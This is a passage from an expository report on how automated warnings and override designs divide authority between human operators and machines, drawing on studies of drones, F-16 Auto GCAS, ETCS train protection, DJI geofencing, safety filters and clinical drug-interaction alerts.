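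Given this figure, one could object that investigators apply the label "bias" in hindsight. They study accidents, and every crew that crashed while landing had continued the approach. Accident reports leave out the crews who also continued but landed safely. Since so many approaches are continued and so few end in a crash, the pilots may understand the risk better than the people who wrote the rule.

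A rough calculation with invented figures shows that the objection has some force. In this example, 4% of approaches are unstable, crews continue 97% of those, and one approach in a million ends in a crash. Even if every crash followed a continued unstable approach, only one such approach in 38,800 would crash. If going around costs 5,000 in fuel and delay and a crash costs 200 million, continuing costs about 5,200 on average. The two choices therefore cost almost the same, before counting the risks of the go-around, which crews seldom fly.

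But the average combines very different approaches. An aircraft that is slightly too fast at 1,000 feet and slowing down is in little danger, while one that is still much too fast at 200 feet above a short, wet runway may well run off the end. A pilot who always continues treats both alike. A rule that requires a go-around if the approach is unstable at a set height would stop the second landing, but it also causes many unnecessary go-arounds in cases like the first. It also spares the crew from judging the risk at the busiest moment of the flight.

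Counting broken rules is therefore a poor way to measure danger. *Air Navigation Safety Performance A Drive to Move Beyond Compliance Metrics* (2026), from CANSO, the air traffic control industry's association, makes the same point about the distances between aircraft. Breaking the minimum distance sometimes carries little risk, and keeping to it doesn't always make an encounter safe.

A fairer test of bias is whether a crew coming to the situation fresh, with the information available at that moment, would have made the same choice. By BFU's account, the Tupolev's crew would probably have chosen differently, so their first decision influenced the second. BFU nevertheless found it understandable that the captain considered his choice correct, given the order he had received and the unclear rules.

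The test is harder to apply to the 97% of unstable approaches, because we cannot tell from the figure how unstable each one was or whether the crew discussed it. Some of those pilots probably weighed the risk and judged it small, while others may never have considered going around. Asking them after a safe landing would not reliably separate the two groups, since a pilot who landed well has a reason to remember the decision as deliberate.

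## How the report is displayed and explained

TCAS gave the Tupolev's crew the instruction "climb, climb" without a reason, and a pilot with five seconds to react would hardly have had time to read one. A verifier that checks a robot's mission before launch can show much more, such as the probability of success and the graphs behind it. This information is useful only if people understand it and make better decisions with it.

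### Launching a robot or sending people

O'Brien and Arkin (2017), in *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, studied ways to display results from VIPARS, a verifier that predicts a robot mission's chance of success. They tested 45 people and excluded four: two who failed a colour blindness test and two who applied information from an earlier scenario to a new one. The remaining 41 were 24 years old on average.

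Each participant worked through five high-risk missions on a laptop. For each one, they read about the robot's task, the dangers, and the limits on time or distance, ran the verifier, and then either launched the robot or left the job to a human team.

All four groups could open the verifier's detailed graphs, but each graph covered only one requirement, such as finishing on time, so users had to switch between graphs and combine the results themselves. For example, if a robot has a 90% chance of finishing on time and, independently, an 80% chance of stopping close enough to its goal, it has a 72% chance of doing both. Three of the groups also had a summary that combined the requirements, shown as a number for one group, a bar for another, and a thumbs up, thumbs down or question mark for the third.

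| Display | People | Errors when the answer was clear | Launched at 70% | Launched at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs and number | 10 | 2 of 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Graphs and bar | 11 | 0 of 33 | 8 | 5 |
| Graphs and symbol | 11 | 1 of 33 | 8 | 6 |
| Graphs only | 9 | 5 of 27 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 41 | 8 of 123 | 29 | 23 |

In three missions, the verifier predicted certain success or certain failure with high confidence, so the correct decision was clear. Participants made 8 errors in these 123 decisions, and 5 of them came from the nine people without a summary. Their error rate was 19%, compared with 3% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant, but the test counted every decision separately although each person made three, so two confused people could have made all five errors. O'Brien and Arkin suggest that people misread the graphs or combined the requirements incorrectly.

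The verifier predicted a 70% chance of success for one of the remaining missions and 30% for the other. Of the 41 participants, 29 launched the robot at 70% and 23 at 30%. O'Brien and Arkin set no correct answer for these missions. Launching at 30% was not necessarily reckless, because the human team would also have faced risks and the verifier's figures are least reliable in this range.

Even an exact figure of 30% would not be enough to decide whether to send a human team. Suppose the team would succeed on nine missions in ten, but someone would die on one in ten. The decision would then depend on how much the mission is worth, which the verifier does not calculate.

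The share of people who launched fell by 15 percentage points between the two missions, while the predicted chance of success fell by 40. The missions also involved different risks, so the smaller drop in launches does not prove that people paid little attention to the prediction.

The summaries did not speed up decisions, because almost everyone who had one also studied the graphs. People without a summary were slightly faster on average, but the difference was not significant. Only the group with the number spent significantly less time on the graphs than the group without a summary (32 seconds compared with 57). The researchers had expected more precise displays to make people more confident in their decisions, but confidence did not differ between the groups.

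The format of the summary made almost no difference, which agrees with earlier research that O'Brien and Arkin cite. But with about ten people per group, the experiment could have detected only large differences. The researchers had planned to show the summary first and the details on request. After the experiment, they proposed making the graphs the main display, with the summary beside them as a check. In *Comparing uncertainty visualizations for a dynamic decision-making task*, participants deciding which objects approaching a city were missiles worth engaging did best when they could switch between displays, which offers some support for giving people more than one view. Adding numerical probabilities had little effect.

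The lives at stake in O'Brien and Arkin's missions were hypothetical, and the participants were few and mostly young. Trained users would probably make fewer mistakes with the graphs, but real missions may have more requirements to combine. The participants also decided before launch, so no mission was under way while they read. An inspection drone that hovered for 57 seconds while its operator studied graphs would use about 0.3 Ah, more than half its reserve.

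### Showing how likely the danger is

A graded warning has several levels that show how likely the danger is, such as yellow for "possible" and red for "probable". Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested these warnings in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), using the simulated chemical plant in which Manzey's group also studied false alarms. Forty-four students did arithmetic while an automatic check flagged 68 of 100 containers. The students could not inspect the containers themselves.

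One group of students saw a red light for all 68 warnings. A second group saw the same number of warnings divided into red and yellow, and a third saw them divided into red, amber and yellow. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average number of responses, assuming that students could not tell true from false warnings of the same colour.

| Warning levels | Warnings and share true | Warnings answered | Needless responses | Bad containers ignored |
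|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 22 | 13 |
| Two | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 11 | 12 |
| Three | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 9 | 9 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless responses. The number of bad containers they let through did not differ significantly, but with groups of about 15 people, a modest reduction could easily have gone undetected.

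The students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow warnings in the three-level system, which was sensible because they lost the same number of points for either kind of error. But a drone operator who should turn back whenever the danger exceeds 5% would be wrong to ignore a battery warning that is true 18% of the time. If that operator reads yellow as "probably fine", grading the warnings could lead to more lost drones.

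The improvement may not require several levels. Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students mostly treated yellow like green and amber like red, as if they had an ordinary alarm that sounded less often. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey therefore added a one-level alarm with a stricter threshold to the comparison in *Do we really need more stages?* (2019). Students with either this alarm or the three-level system distinguished good cases from bad ones better than students with the usual, oversensitive one-level alarm. The strict alarm also led to the fewest misses by person and machine together, even though the alarm itself missed more. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level traffic alert over a two-level one in a cockpit-like task.

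Levels can also show how far a score has risen and for how long. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a display that turns yellow as a "vigilance" score approaches its limit, then turns red with a chime when the score passes it. If the score stays above the limit for more than 10 seconds, a prompt flashes. An operator cannot tell from these levels how often such warnings are true.

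A display can instead state a probability, but designers have to choose the right one. On the drone's simple warning light from the earlier example, a label reading "95% accurate" would be correct, yet only 16% of the warnings are true. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which figure helps people most. Sixty participants kept a simulated drone swarm steady with a joystick while an imperfect detector looked for threats in its images. Depending on the group, they learned one of the following:

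- how often the detector was right overall
- how often its warnings and its silences were right (the predictive values)
- how often it detected a real threat and how often it stayed silent without one

The last group had the lowest total scores. With the less reliable detector, it averaged 9.9 points per trial, compared with 10.6 for people who knew the overall accuracy and 11.0 for those who knew the predictive values. The difference came from steering. When the detector was silent, people who knew the predictive values trusted it without looking at the images 84% of the time, compared with 47% and 38% for the other groups, and so could keep steering more often. The detector was correct 92% of the time when it was silent.

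Neither compliance with the warnings nor the accuracy of threat detection differed significantly. The experiment is therefore a good reason to avoid displaying hit rates, but it does not show that displaying a better statistic prevents bad overrides.

### Giving reasons and evidence

An operator who knows why a warning appeared could, in principle, recognise when the reason does not apply. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether showing people the reasons for software's recommendations helps them catch its mistakes. In each of 200 missions, every one of the 131 students either accepted the software's choice between two uncrewed vehicles or picked the other one. The software was right 75% of the time.

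For half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle. If the software had adjusted a score for rain, for example, a rain symbol and the size of the adjustment appeared above that score. The symbol was missing if the software had left out the rain, so a careful student could find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

When the reasons were displayed, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%, and reached correct decisions about a second faster. But they rejected 73% of the wrong recommendations, about the same as the 72% without reasons. If warnings work the same way, explaining them would reduce unjustified overrides without making justified ones more common. That would still be valuable where missed dangers can cause serious harm. However, the students were choosing between two vehicles, not responding to safety warnings,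 and had up to 25 seconds for each choice.

Half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Seeing this had no overall benefit. Compared with "somewhat", the label "highly" made students accept slightly more correct advice (91% instead of 87%) but reject less of the wrong advice (64% instead of 74%). The labels changed how much students trusted the advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on icing in flight, in which many pilots rejected low-confidence advice every time, even when it was correct. The students in the chemical plant treated yellow warnings in much the same way.

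Raw evidence, such as a current reading or a camera picture, lets the operator check the explanation. The heat image in Manzey and colleagues' experiments nearly removed the cry-wolf effect, as long as people had time to look at it. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey got the best results by combining this kind of check with graded warnings. Checking improved decisions about both graded and ungraded warnings. It made people worse at their other task only when the warnings were ungraded, probably because grading helped them know which warnings to check.

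### Stating the time left and the action

Designers already show operators how much time is left. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), a comparison of small drones, lists one model that shows battery charge only as a bar and another that also shows the remaining flight time. According to *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022), emergency crews use audible warnings and a battery estimate that accounts for the distance home. In the driving simulator of *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a voice asks the driver to take over and adds, "The automation will be deactivated in 30 seconds". None of these sources tests whether stating the time improves decisions.

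The figure could also mislead. The inspection drone at the third tower has 9 minutes of battery left, and an operator who sees only that number may think there is plenty of time. But the drone can hover for only two and a half minutes before a direct flight home would cut into the reserve. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of research on automated cars, notes that when a request to take over comes too early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. Stating the deadline might prevent this by making clear that the warning is early on purpose.

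Further evidence supports naming the action. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, showed 45 people videos from a self-driving car. A signal told them to expect a lane change, a speed change, or one of the two without saying which. Knowing which task to expect cut the average response time from 628 to 585 milliseconds, a saving of 43 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels a little over a metre.

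In half of the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, to simulate a distraction such as a phone call. This interruption reduced the benefit from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Error rates averaged below 1% with either signal, so the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in accuracy. Inagaki's runway experiments are better evidence on accuracy, since "Go" and "Abort" led to better decisions than an engine-failure caution.

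A message that gives both the reason and the action takes longer to read. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* compared showing "why" and "how" information at once with adding it after the initial request. Participants looked at the display less often when the information came later, but perhaps only because there was less to look at. They also watched recorded video instead of controlling a car, so the study does not show which timing leads to safer driving.

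### Advice from several viewpoints

A battery warning covers only one kind of risk, but a drone that turns back may also have to fly over a prison or land on private property. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) proposes giving the operator advice from three simulated advisers: a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor and a Regulatory Auditor. A large language model writes the advice for each role, using prompts that refer to relevant standards, such as US drone regulations and European data protection rules.

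The process starts when a monitor detects a significant change, such as a wind of 22 miles per hour with a worsening forecast. The language model selects the advisers whose subjects are affected, writes advice for each, and then condenses it into a short message. In normal conditions, the operator receives no advice.

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang refined the system using 15 scenarios, then tested it unchanged on three new ones from two drone researchers. One involved a drone with 15% of its battery left, enough for five minutes of flight, and a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn. All three advisers produced text, but the Safety Controller's contained internal variable names and referred to an "urgent need to expedite payload delivery or proceed with a safe landing". An operator with five minutes left needs to know which of the two the battery allows, and that wording does not make it clear.

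The Ethical Governor recommended watching for people who needed help without filming the private property. The Regulatory Auditor recommended staying clear of the property, which was 10 metres away, and monitoring the battery. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang conclude that each adviser stayed strictly within its own subject, but the battery is the Safety Controller's subject.

In one scenario, the advisers also contradicted each other. The Ethical Governor recommended turning the cameras off for privacy, and the Regulatory Auditor recommended recording for accountability. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang consider this useful because it shows the operator a real conflict. It could well help someone planning a flight, but contradictory advice during an emergency may only cause delay. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot claim the system is useful to operators, because they had not yet tried it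 with any. They plan user studies that will also compare automatic advice with advice on request.

In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), the advisers instead check plans made by a swarm of search drones. The operator receives a plan only if the advisers cannot agree or if it needs human approval for another reason. For example, the Regulatory Auditor might object to crossing protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, while the Ethical Governor might rate it as justified.

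This should spare the operator many messages, but the researchers tested it only in simulation. Each step that used the language model GPT-4o took 30 to 45 seconds. At that speed, four or five steps would use up the two and a half minutes that the inspection drone can hover.

### A better message for the drone

Suppose the inspection drone's screen says only "Energy fault" as it finishes at the third tower. The operator cannot tell whether the battery is defective or merely too low for the plan, and does not know what to do. With the figures from the earlier example, the message could read:

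> **Return home now.**
> Tower 4 and the flight home need 10 minutes. The battery should last 9.
> The chance of running out before home is 84%.
> To keep the reserve, decide within 2½ minutes.
> This forecast assumes a landing at home. Is there a safe place to land closer?

The 84% applies to this flight and depends on the forecast's standard deviation of one minute, which the manufacturer would have to check against real flights. A button could show the charge, current and wind readings.

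| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Name the action first | Inagaki's "Go" and "Abort" improved decisions; Berger and colleagues found faster responses but no fewer errors |
| Give the chance of danger on this flight | Du and colleagues support predictive values over hit rates, but found no effect on compliance |
| Use a number, not a symbol | A matter of preference; O'Brien and Arkin found almost no effect of format |
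| Give the reason (10 minutes needed, 9 left) | Tatasciore and colleagues found that people accepted more correct advice but caught no more errors |
| Make the readings available | Wiczorek and Manzey found better decisions, though checking can take time from other tasks |
| State the deadline | Untested |
| State the assumption and ask about other landing places | Untested |
| Keep the message on screen until the operator responds | Untested; the accident in Poole suggests a need |

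The message deliberately has no yellow level, because many operators might ignore it.

The line about landing at home is the most likely to prompt a justified override. An operator whose colleague is waiting with a van under the fourth tower would see at once why the forecast does not apply. But the same line might encourage another operator to risk landing in an unfamiliar field.

Even the changes with some evidence behind them may not work together, because a five-line message takes longer to read than a two-word one. A fair test would give operators either the old message or the new one while they are busy flying. On some flights the battery would really be too low, and on others a safe landing place would be available at the fourth tower. The researchers would have to count both the drones lost through bad overrides and the flights abandoned unnecessarily, because a message that made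 everyone turn back would look successful if they counted only the losses.

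## Ways to divide the final say between person and machine

The way designers divide authority between the person and the machine determines what the drone does if the operator rejects a warning or never reads it, however clear the warning is. Most systems use one of five arrangements. The table lists them from least to most machine authority and shows what the inspection drone would do under each after a low-battery warning.

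| Arrangement | The operator wrongly wants to continue | The monitor gives a false alarm | Nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only | The drone flies on | The operator ignores it and loses nothing | The drone flies on |
| Warn and require confirmation | The operator confirms, and the drone flies on | The drone waits until the operator confirms | The drone hovers and uses up its battery |
| Act unless the person vetoes | The operator cancels the return, and the drone flies on | The drone flies home unless the operator cancels in time | The drone flies home |
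| Act but let the person overpower the action | The drone turns back, but the operator can force it to fly on | The drone turns back until the operator takes over | The drone flies home |
| Act with no override | The drone flies home | The drone flies home, whatever the operator knows | The drone flies home |

PX4's "return advised" message is only a warning, while the countdown before a DJI drone flies home gives the user a veto. Virginia Tech's *Trusted Real-Time Discrimination and Override of Unsanctioned UAV Behavior* proposes something close to a system with no override. Monitors built into separate hardware would take control from the drone's software or operator if malware or a rogue operator made the drone dangerous, and allowing an override would defeat their purpose.

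The five arrangements differ only in what happens after the monitor detects something. If the monitor misses a danger, the operator has to notice it without help under any of them.

When operators are busy, the drone's default action after an unanswered warning matters a great deal. With the invented costs used earlier, flying on after a warning costs 16,100 on average, while turning back costs 5,000. If operators leave one in ten of the 590 warnings unanswered, flying on by default costs about 950,000 in total, and turning back costs about 295,000. The default should therefore be the action with the lower average cost when the warning is the only information available.

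Requiring a person's confirmation is safe only if the machine can wait safely for an answer. A parked robot can wait all day, but the hovering drone has only two and a half minutes. A confirmation screen for a drone in flight therefore needs a time limit and an action the drone will take when time runs out. This turns the confirmation into a veto, because the drone will act unless the person stops it.

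A veto also causes a delay, because the machine does nothing during the countdown. A ten-second countdown is harmless when a battery is draining slowly, but too long when the machine is three seconds from hitting a wall. The machine can avoid this delay by acting immediately and letting the person overpower it, but then every false alarm moves the machine before anyone can object.

Without an override, a false alarm can do more harm than wasting a trip. The drone with a defective motor described earlier would have had to take the riskier route home, and its operator could not have intervened.

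### A simple controller near the edge of the safe region

A machine that acts by itself needs a safe action and a rule for when to take it. The Simplex design provides both with two controllers. The complex controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. The simple controller does much less, such as stopping or hovering, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller run until the system nears the edge of its safe region, then switches to the simple one.

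The safe region includes only states from which the simple controller could still prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe region because no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a drone must not cross a fence line. It flies towards the line at *v* = 10 metres per second and can brake at *a* = 4 metres per second squared, so it needs

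*v*² / (2*a*) = 100 / 8 = 12.5 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks the position every half second, the drone can fly another 5 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch to braking while the drone is still at least 17.5 metres from the line.

De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, built a fence of this kind for a small drone in a laboratory. A user flew the drone with a game controller, and the researchers treated the user's commands as no more predictable than a machine-learning program's. A component called an enforcer passed along any command that would leave the drone able to stop in time, and replaced any other command with a safe one.

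The enforcer sometimes took too long to calculate whether a command was safe, and a correct answer that comes too late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The researchers had therefore added a second enforcer that made the drone hover just before the deadline for each command. This kept the drone inside the fence when the first enforcer was late.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller does not make the safety mechanism harder to check. Engineers can replace the main controller with a neural network, or with a person, without repeating the proof. But the proof still depends on the model of the drone. If a tailwind reduced the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it would need 21.7 metres to stop instead of 17.5 and could stop about 4 metres past the line.

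In this design, a person who cancels the switch hands control back to the unverified controller where the safety proof requires the simple one. This can still be right if the person knows that the fence is in the wrong place, but the proof no longer applies, and safety depends on that person's judgement alone.

### Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

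A warning could not have saved an unconscious pilot. Even conscious pilots do not always recognise a warning or respond to it correctly. Earlier warning systems for US fighters had no statistically significant effect on the rate of such crashes.

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. As long as the path stays clear, the system does nothing. When the path is about to touch the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, a manoeuvre pilots know from training.

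The difficult part of designing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was to avoid interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards the ground, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and rated their anxiety. The results put the threshold at 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still work. Auto GCAS acts only after that point, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that engineers agree an automatic recovery is nuisance-free if it is "timely and aggressive".

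A warning could not wait that long because the pilot needs time to react. It has to rely on a longer forecast, which produces more false alarms. Enforcement can therefore annoy people less than warnings do, although it takes more authority from them. It also leaves little margin for error. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet per second, or at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

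#### How the pilot can override it

The first test team let the pilot override the recovery completely, but later changed its mind. NLR's list of future aviation hazards quotes the engineer Mark Skoog on the reason: in some tests, the aircraft lost hundreds of feet of altitude during an override lasting 0.3 seconds. That agrees with the Arizona figures, since an aircraft falling at 900 feet per second loses 270 feet in 0.3 seconds.

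The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder, up to the aircraft's limits. To stop the recovery, the pilot could press a paddle switch at the base of the stick or push the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. This design blocks the small, confused movements of a disoriented pilot but allows any deliberate override, including a mistaken one.

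Pilots can also switch the whole system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they can set its level of protection too, and the system records its activations. Because pilots can turn the system off, safety depends partly on whether they accept it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* cites a pilot who thought that one mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

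Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that avoiding false alarms did most to win their trust. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that come together as a recovery approaches. The researchers worry that pilots could use these arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Test pilots know the system unusually well, so the interviews are weaker evidence about pilots in ordinary squadrons.

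#### The record

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals as minimums and announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy is adding it to two aircraft types, according to Aviation Week.

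Counting an incident as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, another US fighter. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot heard the system's alert at 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered the aircraft himself, so the warning may well have saved him, but the automatic recovery did not.

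The F-16 total of twelve saves in twelve years is plausible. Between 2000 and 2013, the US military lost 17 F-16s, a little over one a year, in crashes that such a system could have prevented. But the total does not show how often the system succeeds, because it leaves out needless recoveries, crashes that happened despite the system, and flights on which a pilot had switched it off.

### DJI hands the decision to the operator

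DJI moved authority in the opposite direction, from the company to the operator. Its geofencing software used to stop drones from taking off in or entering certain zones, such as those around major airports. Operators with permission to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the zone. On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that its US software would show Federal Aviation Administration zones instead, and that the former no-fly zones would become "enhanced warning zones". The operator now gets a warning and can dismiss it. Under the five arrangements, this change replaced a block that only the company could lift with a confirmation.

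DJI argued that the law gives the operator final responsibility and that the FAA does not require manufacturers to build in geofencing. DJI had added it voluntarily when small drones were new and rules were scarce. The United States had since introduced Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position so that authorities can find offenders. DJI also said that the unlocking procedure had delayed legitimate flights. The company had already made a similar change in several European countries in 2024.

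Brendan Schulman, who had led DJI's policy work, called the decision a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He expected it to most affect pilots who know little about airspace restrictions, and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made flying safer.

The two sides mostly had different operators in mind. A geofence can wrongly block a police pilot who has permission to fly near an airport, because it does not take that permission into account. But it can also stop a beginner who does not know about the restrictions it enforces. Remote ID may deter reckless operators, but it does little about those who do not realise that their flight is illegal, and it helps to find offenders only after the drone is in the air.

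A collision four days before the announcement intensified the debate. On 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing, though the aircraft landed safely. The old system was still in force, so the change cannot have caused the accident, but the accident shows that the old system did not keep every drone out of closed airspace.

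Later figures are also inconclusive. The FAA recorded 411 illegal drone flights near airports in the first quarter of 2025, up 26% from 327 a year earlier. But the new software was released partway through the quarter and took effect only once operators installed it. The figures are based on reported sightings, which can be mistaken and cover all makes of drone. Publicity about drone sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 may also have increased reports.

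A better test would use radio receivers near airports, which can identify many drones by make. Researchers could measure how often DJI drones entered closed zones before and after the update, and compare them with other makes and with DJI drones in countries where the company kept the blocks, over the same period. If only the updated drones entered more often, the software would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to count the legitimate flights that no longer had to wait.

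### A limited override on the railway

DJI's old system used a block, while its new one uses a warning that the operator can dismiss. The European Train Control System (ETCS) falls between the two. It gives each train permission to run up to a certain point and brakes the train automatically if it passes that point. If the train has to go further anyway, for instance because a signalling fault prevents a new permission from arriving, the driver can select a function called "Override".

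By default, the driver can select the override only when the train is standing still. For the next 60 seconds or 200 metres, whichever ends first, the train protection system will not brake the train for passing the point where its permission to move ends. The train may not exceed 30 km/h during this time. National railway authorities can set other values. Operating rules also require the signaller's authorisation, and an onboard recorder stores what the driver did.

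The speed limit reduces the harm if the override is a mistake. A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop from 160 km/h but only about 50 metres from 30 km/h, so at the lower speed the driver has a reasonable chance of stopping for an obstacle that comes into view. At 30 km/h, the train covers the 200 metres in 24 seconds, so the time limit matters only if the train averages less than 12 km/h.

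When the override expires, the train usually continues in a mode called "Staff Responsible", with a default limit of 40 km/h, rather than returning straight to full protection. It stays in this mode until it receives a new permission, and the driver has to check that the line is clear. The expiry prevents one override from also cancelling the protection at the next stopping point, but it does not make the track ahead safe.

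This design would be hard to use in aircraft, because a stationary train can wait while the driver calls the signaller, but an F-16 cannot stop in a dive. A similar override could let the inspection drone fly to the fourth tower and land there, but make no further detour. But the drone could not safely fly much more slowly, because a longer flight would use more of the battery that prompted the warning.

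### Filters that adjust the person's commands

Simplex and ETCS give control to one side or the other, at least for a while. A safety filter shares it by changing the person's command only as much as safety requires. For the drone approaching a fence line, the filter could limit its speed towards the line to

*v* ≤ 0.4 × *d*,

where *d* is the distance to the line in metres and *v* is in metres per second. A pilot who pushes the stick for 8 metres per second gets all of it at 20 metres from the line, 4 at 10 metres and 2 at 5 metres. The filter leaves movement along the line or away from it unchanged. Engineers call a function such as *d*, whose rate of decrease the filter limits in this way, a control barrier function.

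Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup.

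At *λ* = 0 the pilot has full control, and at *λ* = 1 the software does. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second to the left, the software commands 20 to the right, and *λ* is 0.25, the aircraft rolls left at 25 degrees per second.

The pilot deliberately tried to break through altitude limits and enter closed airspace, and the software prevented this in all 14 tests. During the altitude test, *λ* always stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control. *λ* came close to 1 while the pilot tried to roll across the boundary of the closed airspace. The g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the software limited the command, not the measured force. In one test, the pilot ended the run by taking over from the software.

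These results show that the method can work on a fast, full-sized aircraft. But even if the tests had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes out of 14 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The pilot also knew where the limits were and was testing them on purpose. The tests did not cover how a pilot would react to unexpected resistance, or whether a pilot with a good reason to cross a limit would take over in time.

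*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Fisac and colleagues, 2025) studied how people experience such filters. Participants drove a racing car in a realistic simulator, where good driving means staying close to the limit of control. The study compared driving with no assistance, with a conventional filter that steps in abruptly at the last moment, and with a new filter that smoothly adjusts the driver's commands. The new filter learned to estimate danger from simulated driving, without equations for the car's behaviour.

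With the new filter, participants drove more safely and were more satisfied than without help, and they did not feel less comfortable or less in control. They also preferred it to the conventional filter on control, comfort and satisfaction, and the safety benefit remained. This limits the case for intervening at the last moment. Auto GCAS pilots wanted late, aggressive recoveries, but they need those only in rare emergencies, while a racing driver may need help at every corner.

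A smooth filter has a drawback that the study did not set out to test. Drivers who barely notice a correction may not know that the filter is changing their input, so they cannot judge whether it is wrong. They may also credit themselves with skill that the software supplied, which would matter when they drive without it. A small display of how much the filter is changing the driver's input, such as *λ* on a scale, would address both problems but give drivers one more thing to watch.

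### Slowing an override down

Where a person keeps the final say, designers can still make an override harder. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial in US hospitals of an alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. One group of clinicians met a near-block that was hard to override, while the other worked as usual. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts in the first group, compared with 14% of the corresponding cases in the second. But the researchers ended the trial early because the near-block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

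The 57% figure counts prevented overrides without separating bad ones from justified ones, so on its own it would have made the near-block look like a success. The delays affected patients whose doctors had been right. Drone operators do different work from doctors, but a stop that is hard to override would cause the same problem for the operator with a van under the fourth tower.

Requiring a typed reason is a milder obstacle. It makes the operator put the decision into words and gives a later reviewer something to check. If typing takes 20 seconds, the hovering drone uses about 0.11 Ah, or more than a fifth of its reserve. People in a hurry may type a full stop or pick the first item on a list. A better prompt would ask which of the warning's assumptions is false. A pilot with five seconds to follow a TCAS advisory has no time to answer either prompt, so typed reasons are suitable mainly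 before launch or wherever the machine can wait safely.

A second person helps only if they judge independently and can say no. Suppose each of two people approves 20% of bad overrides. If they judge independently, 4% get past both. If the second person copies the first person's decision half the time, 12% do. Differences in rank can also weaken the second check. In Melbourne, the copilot who played down the wind outranked the pilot in the company, and over Überlingen a copilot's objection did not change the captain's decision. A remote colleague with no stake in finishing the job might be more independent but would know less about conditions on site.

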